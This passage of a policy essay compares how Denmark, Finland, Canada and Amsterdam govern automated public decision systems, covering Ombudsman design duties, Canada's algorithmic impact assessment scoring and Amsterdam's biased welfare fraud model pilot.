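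The duty should improve on current practice. In 2025 the OAIC, Australia's information commissioner, checked the websites of 23 agencies and found that only four disclosed that they automated decisions. But a privacy policy describes kinds of decisions, and a person would not learn from it that software has just decided her case. DEWR could have met the duty in 2022 by stating that software cancels payments once an officer finds no reasonable excuse. That statement would have been accurate, and only a reader who knew about the change to "may" would have seen that it described something unlawful.

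## Denmark and Finland: ombudsmen who turned to system design

Australian officials did not check the job-seeker software against the amended law in time. Denmark's Parliamentary Ombudsman wants public authorities to check systems against the law while still building them, and has told them how since 2014. Finland reached a similar position through legislation. After a deputy ombudsman criticised automated tax decisions in 2019, parliament passed rules on what authorities may automate.

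Most of the systems involved apply fixed rules. The exception is Denmark's property valuation system, which uses statistical models.

### From missing copies to system design

Denmark has no administrative courts. Suing a public authority is slow and expensive, while complaining to the Ombudsman is free. The Ombudsman's opinions have therefore shaped Danish administrative law more than court rulings have. *Developing Administrative Law into Handling the Challenges of Digital Government in Denmark* (Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen, 2018) points to an influential handbook that cites more than 700 of these opinions and fewer than 300 rulings.

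The early cases about software concerned ordinary paperwork. In 1997 the Ombudsman dealt with a municipality that could not reprint exact copies of its pension notices, and in 2003 with one that had kept no copies of its letters demanding payment. Without a copy, someone challenging such a letter may be unable to show what it said.

Other systems made it hard to find old decisions. When the Ombudsman investigated how the police handled requests to defer or cancel fines, the police could not find the cases the office asked for. The University of Copenhagen could search its student-grant files only by identity number. Its staff could not look up how they had treated other students in the same position, so the Ombudsman doubted that they could decide similar cases consistently.

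People also complained that they could not use a representative. Danish law lets a person have someone else deal with an authority for them, but many online services had no function for this. Most people must use these services, so a woman might be unable to apply for something on her elderly father's behalf.

An official could fix any one of these cases by hand, but the next person would face the same problem. So the Ombudsman began to examine how authorities designed their systems. Under the principle that Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen call "administrative law by design", an authority must build the requirements of administrative law into its software and the work around it, because people have the same rights whether an official or a computer handles their case.

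### The EFI debt-collection system

In February 2005 the Danish government introduced a bill to bring public debt collection under one authority and replace ten computer systems with one. The new system, EFI, was due in the first half of 2007. In May 2005, before the tax ministry had a finished specification, the Ombudsman asked the ministry how it would make sure that EFI complied with administrative law.

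Little came of this early start, as the Ombudsman's opinion on the case shows (Folketingets Ombudsmand, *Overholdelse af forvaltningsretlige krav i forbindelse med udviklingen af SKATs IT-system, EFI*, 2014). The ministry replied that the project could call on lawyers if needed. The Ombudsman heard nothing for two and a half years and sent a reminder. In 2008 the ministry promised to pay special attention to the law during the design phase. It did not adequately explain how EFI would comply with administrative law until 2014, when part of the system was already running. It also admitted that nobody seemed to have documented compliance during the project.

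The Ombudsman called the missing documentation very regrettable but closed the case. The ministry and the tax authority had vouched for EFI's legality, and the office had no immediate grounds to dispute that. It said it could reach a final view only by examining individual cases.

The tax authority wanted EFI to deduct debts from people's wages without their consent and with almost no work by staff, but the system turned out to be unlawful. According to Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen, it broke the debt-collection legislation, the Data Protection Act and the rule that people must have a chance to comment before an authority decides their case. In 2015 a legal review found little or no reliable documentation of how EFI worked, and concluded that the tax authority did not fully know what the system was deciding. The authority eventually shut it down. It is unclear how much money EFI collected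 unlawfully or from how many people.

In 2005 the government expected one-off computer costs of about 50 million kroner, including the new collection system. A year later, it put the cost of that system at almost 158 million. Gøtze (2024), in *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law*, gives an estimate of 1.5 billion kroner (about €200 million) for cleaning up after the failure, more than nine times the 2006 budget. Extra legal work costing a tenth of that budget, or about 16 million kroner, would have been worth paying for even with a 2% chance of preventing the clean-up.

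That calculation is biased towards early checks because it is based on a system that failed. Danish authorities use more than 4,000 digital tools and systems, according to a 2024 report for the Nordic Council of Ministers. Spending 16 million kroner on each would total more than 64 billion, so authorities need to save the most thorough checks for the systems that could do the most harm.

EFI also shows the limits of asking questions early. The Ombudsman raised the right issue nine years before the opinion, but could not delay the launch and had no independent examination of the software to check the ministry's assurances against.

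### The duties in order

The EFI opinion did more for later systems than for EFI itself, because it explained how authorities should organise the work. The Ombudsman has since added to it, most recently in Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Skatteforvaltningens udvikling af den automatiserede SMV-løsning* (2026), an opinion about software for a small-business VAT exemption. An authority should now:

1. map the types of case the system will affect and the steps each case may go through;
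2. map the law that applies, including procedural rules such as the right to comment before a decision;
3. design the system to follow those rules in every course a case might take, with lawyers involved in the specification, design and testing;
4. test the system before launch, together with any other systems it depends on;
5. check after launch that it works lawfully and that no new problems have appeared.

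The first three duties date from 2014. Hanne Marie Motzfeldt, a law professor in Copenhagen, writes that the duties to test and monitor date from 2022 (*An emerging new sub-discipline within Danish Administrative Law*, 2024).

In a debt-collection system, the first step should identify people who dispute the debt or have already paid it. The second should establish that they can comment before the authority takes money from their wages. The system must therefore send a letter, wait for an answer and pass any objection to an official. Before launch, testers should enter a test case in which a debtor replies that she paid last month, and check that the system stops the deduction.

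Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen call the mapping a "good administration impact assessment". It mainly assesses whether a system will comply with the law, so it might not reveal that a lawful system hurts one group more than another.

The mapping also affects who interprets the law. When officials work out in detail what a statute requires, programmers only have to translate the result into code, but if officials leave gaps, a private supplier may decide what the statute means. Danish authorities cannot hand public power to a company without legislation. In 2017 the Ombudsman applied this principle to the national digital login, which people needed to reach much of the public sector. A private company was deciding who could have a login, and the authorities agreed to seek legislation.

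The 2026 opinion allows an authority to automate only steps that need no individual judgement. It also warns that software can miss facts that nobody anticipated. How much an authority prepares should depend on how much it automates, how much the decision matters to people and how much work staff still do by hand. This is a sensible way to limit the work of checking thousands of systems, although the authority itself is the first to judge what is important.

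### Rental income and connected systems

Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Udviklingen af it-systemet Deleøkonomisk Indberetningsløsning* (2022) extended the mapping to connected systems. The opinion concerned a system through which rental platforms report what people earn by letting out homes, cars and boats.

The system makes no decisions. It sends the figures to a national income register, which Motzfeldt says connects it to systems used by more than 150 other public bodies. Those bodies use the data to calculate taxes and benefits and to look for fraud.

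Suppose a platform reports that a woman earned 80,000 kroner in rent when she earned 8,000. The tax authority might overcharge her, and the benefits agency might cut her housing support. Neither agency collected the figure, and reporting it isn't a decision she could appeal. Each agency could assume that someone else was responsible for giving her a chance to correct it.

The Ombudsman concluded that an authority must look beyond the system it is building and work out with the other authorities where in the chain people will be able to comment and receive reasons, and who is responsible for each step. As Motzfeldt points out, the Ombudsman did not require anyone to check the reported figures at a particular stage. Authorities can therefore choose the least burdensome point at which a check is effective, but they could also agree on a weak check. The Ombudsman did not test how the system worked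 in practice, so the opinion does not show how often the figures were wrong.

The investigation also found that the agency building the system had knowingly launched it without support for representatives. The Ombudsman had criticised another system over the same right in 2012. The agency evidently knew from ten years of opinions what the law required, but it still put other features first.

### How much weight the opinions carry

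The Ombudsman's opinions are not legally binding, though authorities generally follow them. Some of the norms behind them have become law. The right to comment before a decision, for example, began as a principle of good administration and later became part of the Public Administration Act. Motzfeldt thinks the newer duties have become binding principles or are close to it. The Ombudsman has cited her work in support of these duties, so she is not a detached observer, but she describes this exchange openly.

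The opinions have changed official guidance and working methods. After a further inquiry, Folketingets Ombudsmand (2014) reported that the finance ministry and its digital agency would advise authorities on the legal requirements for new systems. The tax agency later said it was bringing lawyers into projects earlier, according to a letter about limits on what taxpayers can enter online (Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Skatteforvaltningens overvejelser ved indførelse af begrænsninger i adgangen til at indberette oplysninger*).

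It is harder to show that later systems made fewer mistakes. In 2019 Danish municipalities began using a new system for sickness benefits. A company owned by their national association had bought it from a private supplier. Faults in the system delayed cases and led to wrong decisions. When the Ombudsman asked three municipalities about the faults, the municipalities had to get the answers from the company. The report for the Nordic Council of Ministers cites an estimate of up to 110 million kroner in wrong payments to small businesses and self-employed people between November 2019 and March 2022.

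Denmark's new property valuations, which are used to tax homeowners, also went badly. The government had suspended the old system in 2013 because of serious faults, so officials had ten years to prepare a replacement. In September 2023 the valuation agency published preliminary values for 2022 generated entirely by computer models. Folketingets Ombudsmand (2024) describes extensive press coverage, including reports of homes where the land alone was valued at much more than the whole property. A simple check before publication could have flagged such results for an official to examine. Gøtze describes the Ombudsman's criticism of the agency's data checks and quality work as rather cautious.

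To establish whether a model values homes accurately, the agency would have to compare the model's estimates with sale prices and decide how large an error it could accept. Mapping the law cannot establish this, and the Danish duties require testing but do not set an acceptable level of error.

Homeowners could not appeal against the preliminary values, even though these affected their tax. If the agency valued a 3 million kroner house at 4 million and the tax rate was 0.5% (invented figures), the owner would overpay by 5,000 kroner a year and could not complain until the final valuation. The agency could reopen the case, but the owner could not make it do so. Gøtze also finds it unclear whether owners who later win will get full compensation. Parliament had limited after-the-fact review in a system whose advance checks were inadequate.

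The VAT system, which started in January 2025, is a more encouraging example. It mostly compares a company's turnover with fixed limits, such as €100,000 a year across the EU. The team worked with the officials drafting the legislation, and staff handle harder assessments by hand. The Ombudsman did not test whether the system's decisions were correct, though.

One tax project was better prepared, but Denmark's human rights institute, Institut for Menneskerettigheder, has concluded that authorities still pay too little attention to people's basic rights when developing digital services. It wants the government and parliament to impose stricter requirements.

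### Finland's 2019 decision and 2023 rules

The Finnish case raised the more basic question of whether an authority could let software decide at all. Finland's Tax Administration was issuing large numbers of decisions that no official had looked at. In November 2019, Deputy Ombudsman Maija Sakslin concluded that this practice did not meet the constitution's requirements.

Finland's constitution requires an Act of parliament to authorise any use of public power, and tax legislation did not clearly authorise fully automated decisions. Finnish officials are personally answerable for the lawfulness of what they do, but it was unclear who would answer for a decision that no official had made. Taxpayers also needed adequate reasons for decisions and a way to find out how the Tax Administration had reached them. Correcting individual tax bills would not have solved these problems.

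Parliament responded with general legislation that took effect in May 2023. The main provisions are in the Administrative Procedure Act and the Information Management Act. Tax and customs also have special rules.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may automate a decision only if the decision needs no case-by-case judgement or an official has already made that judgement. The software must follow rules that the authority drew up in advance from the legislation. An authority therefore cannot let a machine-learning model make the decision based on patterns in past cases.

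Suppose a benefit is available to anyone under 25 whose income is below a fixed limit. Software could decide the whole claim. If the law also allows payment for "special reasons", an official would have to decide whether such reasons exist, and the software could then calculate the amount.

The Information Management Act governs a system both before and during its use. An authority must formally decide to put the system into use and specify who is responsible for it. It must also document the decision rules and the testing, monitor the quality of the results and deal with errors. This largely answers Sakslin's question about responsibility, because officials are answerable for the rules and for the choice to use them, even though they may not see each case.

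The legislation also protects after-the-fact review. An authority can generally automate a decision about a person only if that person can ask for a free administrative review by an official. This requirement doesn't apply to decisions that give people what they asked for. The authority also has to tell people that it decided their case automatically.

A Finnish authority therefore cannot replace review with thorough testing, though the guarantee of review helps only those who ask for it. The Danish parliament, by contrast, let an automated valuation affect people's tax before they could challenge it.

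### Duties from cases and duties from statute

The Danish approach adapts more easily than the Finnish one. When the rental-platform case exposed a gap between connected systems, the Ombudsman could extend the duties without waiting for parliament. Finland's rules apply to automated decisions, so they might not cover a similar system that only collects and forwards data.

Finland's approach is easier to enforce because a person can point out that an authority automated a decision when the statute did not allow it, or never formally approved the system. A Danish authority that ignores the Ombudsman's advice may receive only criticism. The Danish approach also depends on a respected ombudsman and honest answers from authorities, so it might have achieved little against the Australian officials who misled their Ombudsman about Robodebt.

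A country starting from scratch would do better to put the minimum duties in a statute and let an ombudsman develop them through cases. Finland took about three and a half years to pass its statute after Sakslin's decision, but that was still much quicker than the nine years between the Danish Ombudsman's first letter about EFI and the opinion that set out the duties.

### When the duties become paperwork

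Either kind of duty can produce documents that do not improve the software. A team might complete its legal mapping after it has settled the design, or copy most of the text from an earlier project.

The Danish VAT project shows how this could happen. A preliminary legal analysis in May 2023 noted that nobody had yet described the technical solution, so the full assessment would have to wait. It also warned that time pressure might lead the team to overlook legal problems. The team finished the full assessment late and, in its own evaluation, treated this as a lesson for future projects.

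The tax agency replied that the project's lawyers had taken part throughout development, so the legal questions had been dealt with even though the document was late. This defence is reasonable, because lawyers who help design a system can do more good than a well-written assessment nobody uses. But outsiders cannot easily verify what the lawyers did without records from the time.

Finland's formal decision gives an authority a clear point at which to stop a bad system, but it comes near the end, when the authority may have spent most of the money and announced a launch date. An official who finds a serious fault at that stage will be under pressure to sign anyway. Authorities should therefore finish the main legal mapping before they commit to a design, and update it before the final approval. Someone outside the project should also test the software itself.

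### Laws written for software

Gøtze, who also teaches law in Copenhagen, is concerned about what happens before an authority designs anything. In 2018 Denmark's main political parties agreed to make new legislation "digitally ready", so ministries must now consider whether a proposed law is simple enough for digital administration and uses objective criteria where possible. The Agency for Digital Government, formerly part of the finance ministry, reviews bills before they reach parliament.

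Gøtze warns that this encourages politicians to remove discretion because computers cannot easily apply it. Discretion lets an official respond to circumstances that parliament did not foresee. Without it, officials may have to keep applying a rule that produces bad results until parliament changes the law. People keep their procedural rights, but those rights protect them less if the official hearing their case has no power to reach a different result.

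The duties the Ombudsman sets for authorities add to this pressure, because they include considering whether the law needs to change to suit automation. Such a change is harmless when a VAT exemption depends on turnover, but more worrying when a benefit depends on how an illness affects someone's life.

Supporters of digitally ready laws argue that clear criteria treat people more equally and leave staff more time for difficult cases. Gøtze accepts that these laws have benefits, and the 2018 agreement leaves room for discretion in areas such as taking children into care. He shows that Danish law has lost discretion but does not measure how much. The Dutch childcare affair supports his concern, though, since judges there treated the lack of a hardship clause as a reason to uphold ruinous demands.

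Finland's rules offer a way to keep both discretion and most of the savings from automation. If 5% of 100,000 claims a year needed an official's judgement, and each took half an hour, the work would come to 2,500 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Recognising those 5,000 claims is harder, because the software can pick out only the circumstances that somebody thought to ask about.

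## Canada: a compulsory impact assessment before launch

Before using an automated decision system, Canada's federal departments must assess how much harm it could do and publish the result. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that sets management rules for the government, introduced this requirement in 2019 in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Unlike Finland, which lets software decide only where no case-by-case judgement is needed, Canada also lets departments automate decisions that require judgement, but it requires more safeguards as the risk rises.

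The directive instructs departments but lacks the legal force of a statute. Canada has no general AI law, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), although a privacy bill introduced in June 2026 includes some duties for automated decisions.

### Which systems need an assessment

About 97 institutions must follow the directive, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The tax agency is exempt under its own legislation. The directive covers systems that use fixed rules or machine learning, including those that only help an official decide. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless a department significantly modifies them.

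The guide also excludes software that only automates calculations or applies straightforward legal criteria. That makes sense for checking an age limit, but the officials who planned Robodebt thought the law allowed averaging. They could have classed it as a calculation and skipped the assessment.

### From answers to safeguards

The assistant deputy minister in charge of a program is responsible for its assessment. The May 2026 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* advises departments to use a team with expertise in the service, the data and the system's design. The team answers the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it checks that the answers match what it built. The department publishes the second version.

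The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Those about data (55 points) and the effects on people (52) are worth the most. The rest cover the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, data quality, fair procedure and privacy.

The risk score, expressed as a percentage of 169, determines which of four levels the system falls into. The last two columns of the table below follow the 2023 wording of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

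| Level | Score | Who can make the final decision | Special approval for launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | Software or an official | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | Software or an official | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | An official only | The department's most senior official |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | An official only | The Treasury Board |

From Level II upward, the department must get an outside expert to review the system, publish at least a summary of the review and tell the public that it uses automation. It must also explain each refusal to the person concerned, whereas at Level I a general explanation of common results is enough. At Levels III and IV, it must also publish a description of the system, and Level IV requires at least two expert reviewers.

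At every level, a department must publish the assessment, test for bias, monitor results and tell people how they can challenge a decision. However, the directive only requires the department to offer appeals that already exist, so a person with no right of appeal does not gain one.

### How one point can lower the level

Suppose a department builds a machine-learning model to decide disability benefit claims. The team scores the project at 12 points, the system at 9, the algorithm at 9, the decision at 6, the impact at 28 and the data at 32. The total of 96 is 57% of the maximum, which puts the model at Level III.

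If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the department deducts 15% from its risk score. The team therefore needs at least 62 of the 77 points. This would lower its risk score from 96 to 81.6, or 48%, and move the model from Level III to Level II.

That single point would allow the model to refuse claims without an official. The department would no longer have to get its most senior official's approval for the launch, require staff to take training courses, or publish the fuller description.

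It is reasonable to reward departments that reduce risk. But a team can earn many of the mitigation points through consultation and privacy work, which may do little to prevent a wrongful refusal, and the reward can remove a safeguard that would have caught the error. It would be safer to keep the impact level fixed and reward good mitigation another way, such as with less frequent reassessment.

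The deduction can move a system from Level III to Level II if its risk score is between about 86 and 99, which is roughly a third of the Level III range. It can also move systems in about half of the Level IV range to Level III.

Another rule can lower the level without any mitigation. Under the guidance, a team that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where a low score counts against the project, but for risk questions it makes a project look safer when the team knows less. If the disability team did not know the answers behind 12 of its 96 points, its score would fall to 84, just under 50%, and the model would again drop to Level II. Unknown risks should get the highest score until the team knows the answer.

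Three published assessments did not earn the deduction. An employment insurance tool scored 30 for risk and 29 for mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. A federal police tool for recognising images scored 39 and 16 (Government of Canada), and an immigration system scored 52 and 35 (IRCC, 2023). These scores are hard to compare with today's because the government has changed the scoring over time (World Privacy Forum, 2024). But they show that a project can go ahead with modest mitigation, since the only penalty in the scoring is missing the deduction.

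### Departments marking their own work

A department's answers set the system's impact level, which determines whether an outsider has to check those answers. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* rightly asks peer reviewers whether the answers are accurate, whether documents support them and whether any errors point to a different level. But a department that wrongly scores a system at Level I does not need a peer reviewer, so peer review misses the low scores that do the most damage. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that departments also choose their own reviewers.

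The immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), had published seven assessments by late 2023, more than any other federal body. All seven systems were at Level II, and four of them used AI. In *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question from a member of parliament, IRCC said that nobody had found it in breach of the directive and that it had received a "perfect score" for compliance in an internal government review.

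All seven may have belonged at Level II, particularly if officers still made the refusals. But an outsider cannot confirm this from the scores, and a department can follow every step of the directive and still publish a late or uninformative assessment.

The number of systems without an assessment is harder to establish. AI Today's *Canada's next AI challenge is execution, not strategy*, which summarises a Hill Times analysis from April 2026, puts it in the hundreds. A large gap is plausible because the most active department had published only seven assessments by late 2023. However, the summary does not list the systems. Departments also still had time to act, since the deadline for systems from before 24 June 2025 was 24 June 2026, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*.

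The government has tightened the directive in stages. A 2022 review found that the directive did not specify when departments had to release their assessments and did not require them to publish peer reviews (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat). The 2023 wording required departments to release the assessment and at least a summary of the peer review before launch. People consulted for the review also wanted a public register of systems, stronger oversight and better assessments (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat). In a second round, some asked for open data on compliance, and the government left the scoring method for a future review (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*).

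The directive was revised again in June 2025. The proposals behind the revision, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), included central monitoring and a signed summary of compliance before launch. Departments must now approve their assessments on a schedule, whereas under the 2023 wording they only had to review and update them. The questionnaire in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has also grown, from 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions in May 2024 to 65 and 41 now.

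A required approval makes it easier to hold a particular official responsible, but it does not make the assessment independent. Below Level IV, nobody outside the department has to approve the launch. Sanchez-Graells's proposed licensing authority would fill that gap, though at a much higher cost.

A department must update its assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change, but a change in the law does not trigger an update. In the Australian job-seeker case, the software stayed the same after the law changed, so under Canada's rule only a scheduled review could have caught the error. Adding legal changes to the list of triggers would be a simple improvement.

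### What the visa assessment disclosed

IRCC uses software to sort visitor visa applications. It began in 2018 with a pilot for online applications from China, according to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. The assessment appeared on the Open Government Portal on Friday 21 January 2022. The following Monday, IRCC (2022) announced that it was extending the software to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada.

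Outsiders therefore had a weekend to read the assessment before the announcement. The directive does not require a public comment period, so this timing may have complied with it. The peer review dated from 2018, before the directive, and IRCC acknowledges on its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page that the review does not cover everything departments should consider under the directive.

The software combines machine learning with rules written by officers. It picks out routine applications, such as those from certain people whom Canada approved to visit in the past ten years, and sorts the rest by complexity (IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022)). It can find a routine applicant eligible, but an officer checks whether the person is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. Only an officer can refuse an application.

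*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the assessment and the peer review with what applicants wrote online. The National Research Council's peer review identifies the model as a decision tree, which sorts applications through a series of simple tests. The reviewers praised its clarity but suggested trying more complex models. IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

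The assessment itself explains much less. It mentions bias tests, audit trails and records of officers overriding the system, but repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public. It gives little detail about which facts the model uses or how it measures complexity, partly because only nine of the form's 65 risk questions call for a long written answer.

IRCC has a fair reason for some secrecy. The other immigration assessment, which scored 52, says the department may withhold its rules to protect the integrity of the immigration system. If applicants knew exactly what made a file "routine", some would tailor their applications to match. But IRCC could publish waiting times and refusal rates for each category, broken down by nationality, without revealing the rules. Outsiders could then see whether the sorting affected some groups more than others.

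### What applicants wrote

To study applicants' experiences, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about moving to Canada. They used software to group the posts by topic into 42 clusters. Three clusters, with about 5% of the posts, dealt specifically with visitor visas, and they then read and coded those posts by hand.

Applicants tried to work out the criteria from each other's results. They asked how much money they needed in the bank, whether a US visa would speed things up and whether a family should apply together. One person said Canada had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds, although he had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Others compared waiting times, which some put at more than a year.

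A delay could harm applicants even if they might still be approved later. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November, but Canada had already refused them visas once. A visa in January would have come too late for the birth, yet the assessment treats a refusal as reversible and rates the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

These posts cannot show that the software caused any refusal or delay. Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, and those who posted rarely knew whether software had influenced their case. Applicants would face some of this uncertainty even without the software, because an officer also has to judge how much money is enough. The study has stronger evidence that the published documents did not answer applicants' questions.

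Das and colleagues also argue that the software mostly speeds up applications that were already easy, which leaves people with complicated files waiting. This is likely, but the software may still be worthwhile if officers spend the time it saves on the complicated files. Waiting times for each category would show whether they do.

### Contesting a refusal in court

The Federal Court has considered the use of software in immigration refusals, though the best-known arguments concern a different tool, Chinook. IRCC has used this Microsoft Excel-based tool since 2018 to show officers condensed versions of applicants' files. Lawyers complained that officers relied on these summaries and gave generic reasons for refusals. IRCC replied that Chinook is not AI and does not make decisions.

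In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been denied a work permit objected to the use of Chinook. The court considered the use of AI irrelevant because an officer had made the decision and the judge's task was to decide whether it was fair and reasonable.

Under this approach, the court can still set aside a refusal that makes no sense, such as one that ignores a bank statement, whatever software the officer used. But the approach offers little help if the software influenced how closely the officer looked at the file, because the officer's reasons will not mention that. IRCC says it does not show officers the visa system's rules or analysis, which reduces the risk of direct influence, but an officer may still know that a file came from the complex pile.

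The directive has not filled this gap for Chinook, which is missing from IRCC's 2023 list of assessments. The tool predates the April 2020 cut-off, although the government's guide says a newer tool that summarised files for officers deciding eligibility would need an assessment.

In court, the visa triage assessment would probably help the government more than the applicant. It supports the argument that an officer makes every refusal, and it gives the applicant no rule to dispute. Das and colleagues do not report anyone using it to contest a refusal. It has been more useful to researchers, who could compare its claims with applicants' accounts.

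An applicant would need information about her own file. The duty to explain refusals covers Level II systems like this one, but applicants on Reddit described letters that gave only generic grounds. If she learned from the refusal letter that the software had treated her application as complex because it found no earlier visa, she could send a copy of the visa and ask an officer to look again.

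## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: tested and abandoned before full use

A Canadian department can launch a system once it has completed an assessment and met the requirements for the system's risk level. Amsterdam added a trial on real applicants before full use of Smart Check, a machine-learning model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The trial took place in 2023, after years of development and review. The city could not rule out discrimination and abandoned the model that November.

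The news organisations Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw investigated the project together. Their main account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave the reporters its code and documents almost immediately. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the reporters' tests themselves and sent back totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains.

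### What the city built

Amsterdam's caseworkers read every welfare application and refer doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. An investigation may delay payments. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told reporters that more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong.

Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find a real problem in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the money. After the national childcare benefits scandal, officials also wanted to show that they could use such software fairly. They expected the model to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

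Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see which facts raised a score. It used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city excluded gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, whose university laboratory the city consulted, warned that such records can reflect prejudice. If investigators had wrongly found fault with one ethnic group more often, the model could learn to flag that group more often. The city also admitted that staff had to use their own judgement when labelling a case "investigation worthy". This also weakens the bias tests, which counted a flag as wrong only if an investigator found nothing to pursue.

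The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city also lists assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights.

### A measure of fairness

The city tested for bias by dividing the number of people the model wrongly flagged in each group by the total number of applicants in that group. The invented figures below compare this measure with two others.

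| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applications with a real problem | 20 | 40 |
| Applicants flagged | 20 | 40 |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 10% | 10% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 50% | 25% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing wrong | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The model treats the two groups equally by the city's measure. But a flag in Group A is twice as likely to be a mistake, and people with sound applications are more likely to be investigated if they are in Group B. The measures conflict, as they did for the American model that predicted reoffending, because the groups differ in how often their applications have problems.

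The city chose its measure because needless investigations hurt people, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected another measure, the share of flags that were wrong, as too focused on efficiency. That reasoning is sensible, but the measure in the last row of the table would have fit it better, because only people with nothing wrong can be investigated needlessly.

The choice of measure made a large difference to how biased the first model looked. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by citizenship. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so the non-Dutch rate was about 30% higher. Among applicants with nothing wrong, it flagged 43.9% of non-Dutch applicants and 25.9% of Dutch ones, a rate about 70% higher for the non-Dutch group. Yet flags on Dutch applicants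 were more likely to be mistaken (39.6%, against 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants).

### Correcting the first model

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the files it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Although nationality was not an input, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

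The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before they automate a task. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the model's bias.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contains 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom had a real problem, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom did. If each of the 60 counts as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants counts as one and a quarter, the non-Western group has the equivalent of 50 cases with a problem and 50 without. Swapping the two weights does the same for the Western group. The model is then less likely to treat facts that are common among non-Western applicants as signs of a problem.

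In tests, this nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The model also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, so the bias against men remained. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and that gap grew.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting an average could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. Testing more combinations of characteristics would help up to a point, but smaller groups have fewer cases, which makes it harder to tell bias from chance.

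### The live pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications over a few months in the spring and summer of 2023. It began in April according to the city's sources, but took place between June and August according to Lighthouse Reports. The city had set two main tests for the model: whether it treated groups fairly and whether it chose cases better than caseworkers did.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. Its bias had also reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The reporters found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not checked for.

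The model probably made the extra flags because more than half of its training cases had a problem, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. For example, a model might find 60% of the applications with problems and wrongly flag 4% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 applications, it would make 300 correct flags and 20 wrong ones if half had problems, but 30 correct flags and 38 wrong ones if only 50 did. The city could have reduced wrong flags by raising the score at which the model flagged someone, but it would then have missed more real problems.

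The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, the gap would be 22%. A model that treated men and women identically would produce a gap at least that large in nearly one pilot in five. At that rate of wrong flags, the city would need about 7,000 applications to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

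The city's evaluation was more favourable than the reporters' account. According to a project overview on Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The reporters found it no better than caseworkers at choosing cases.

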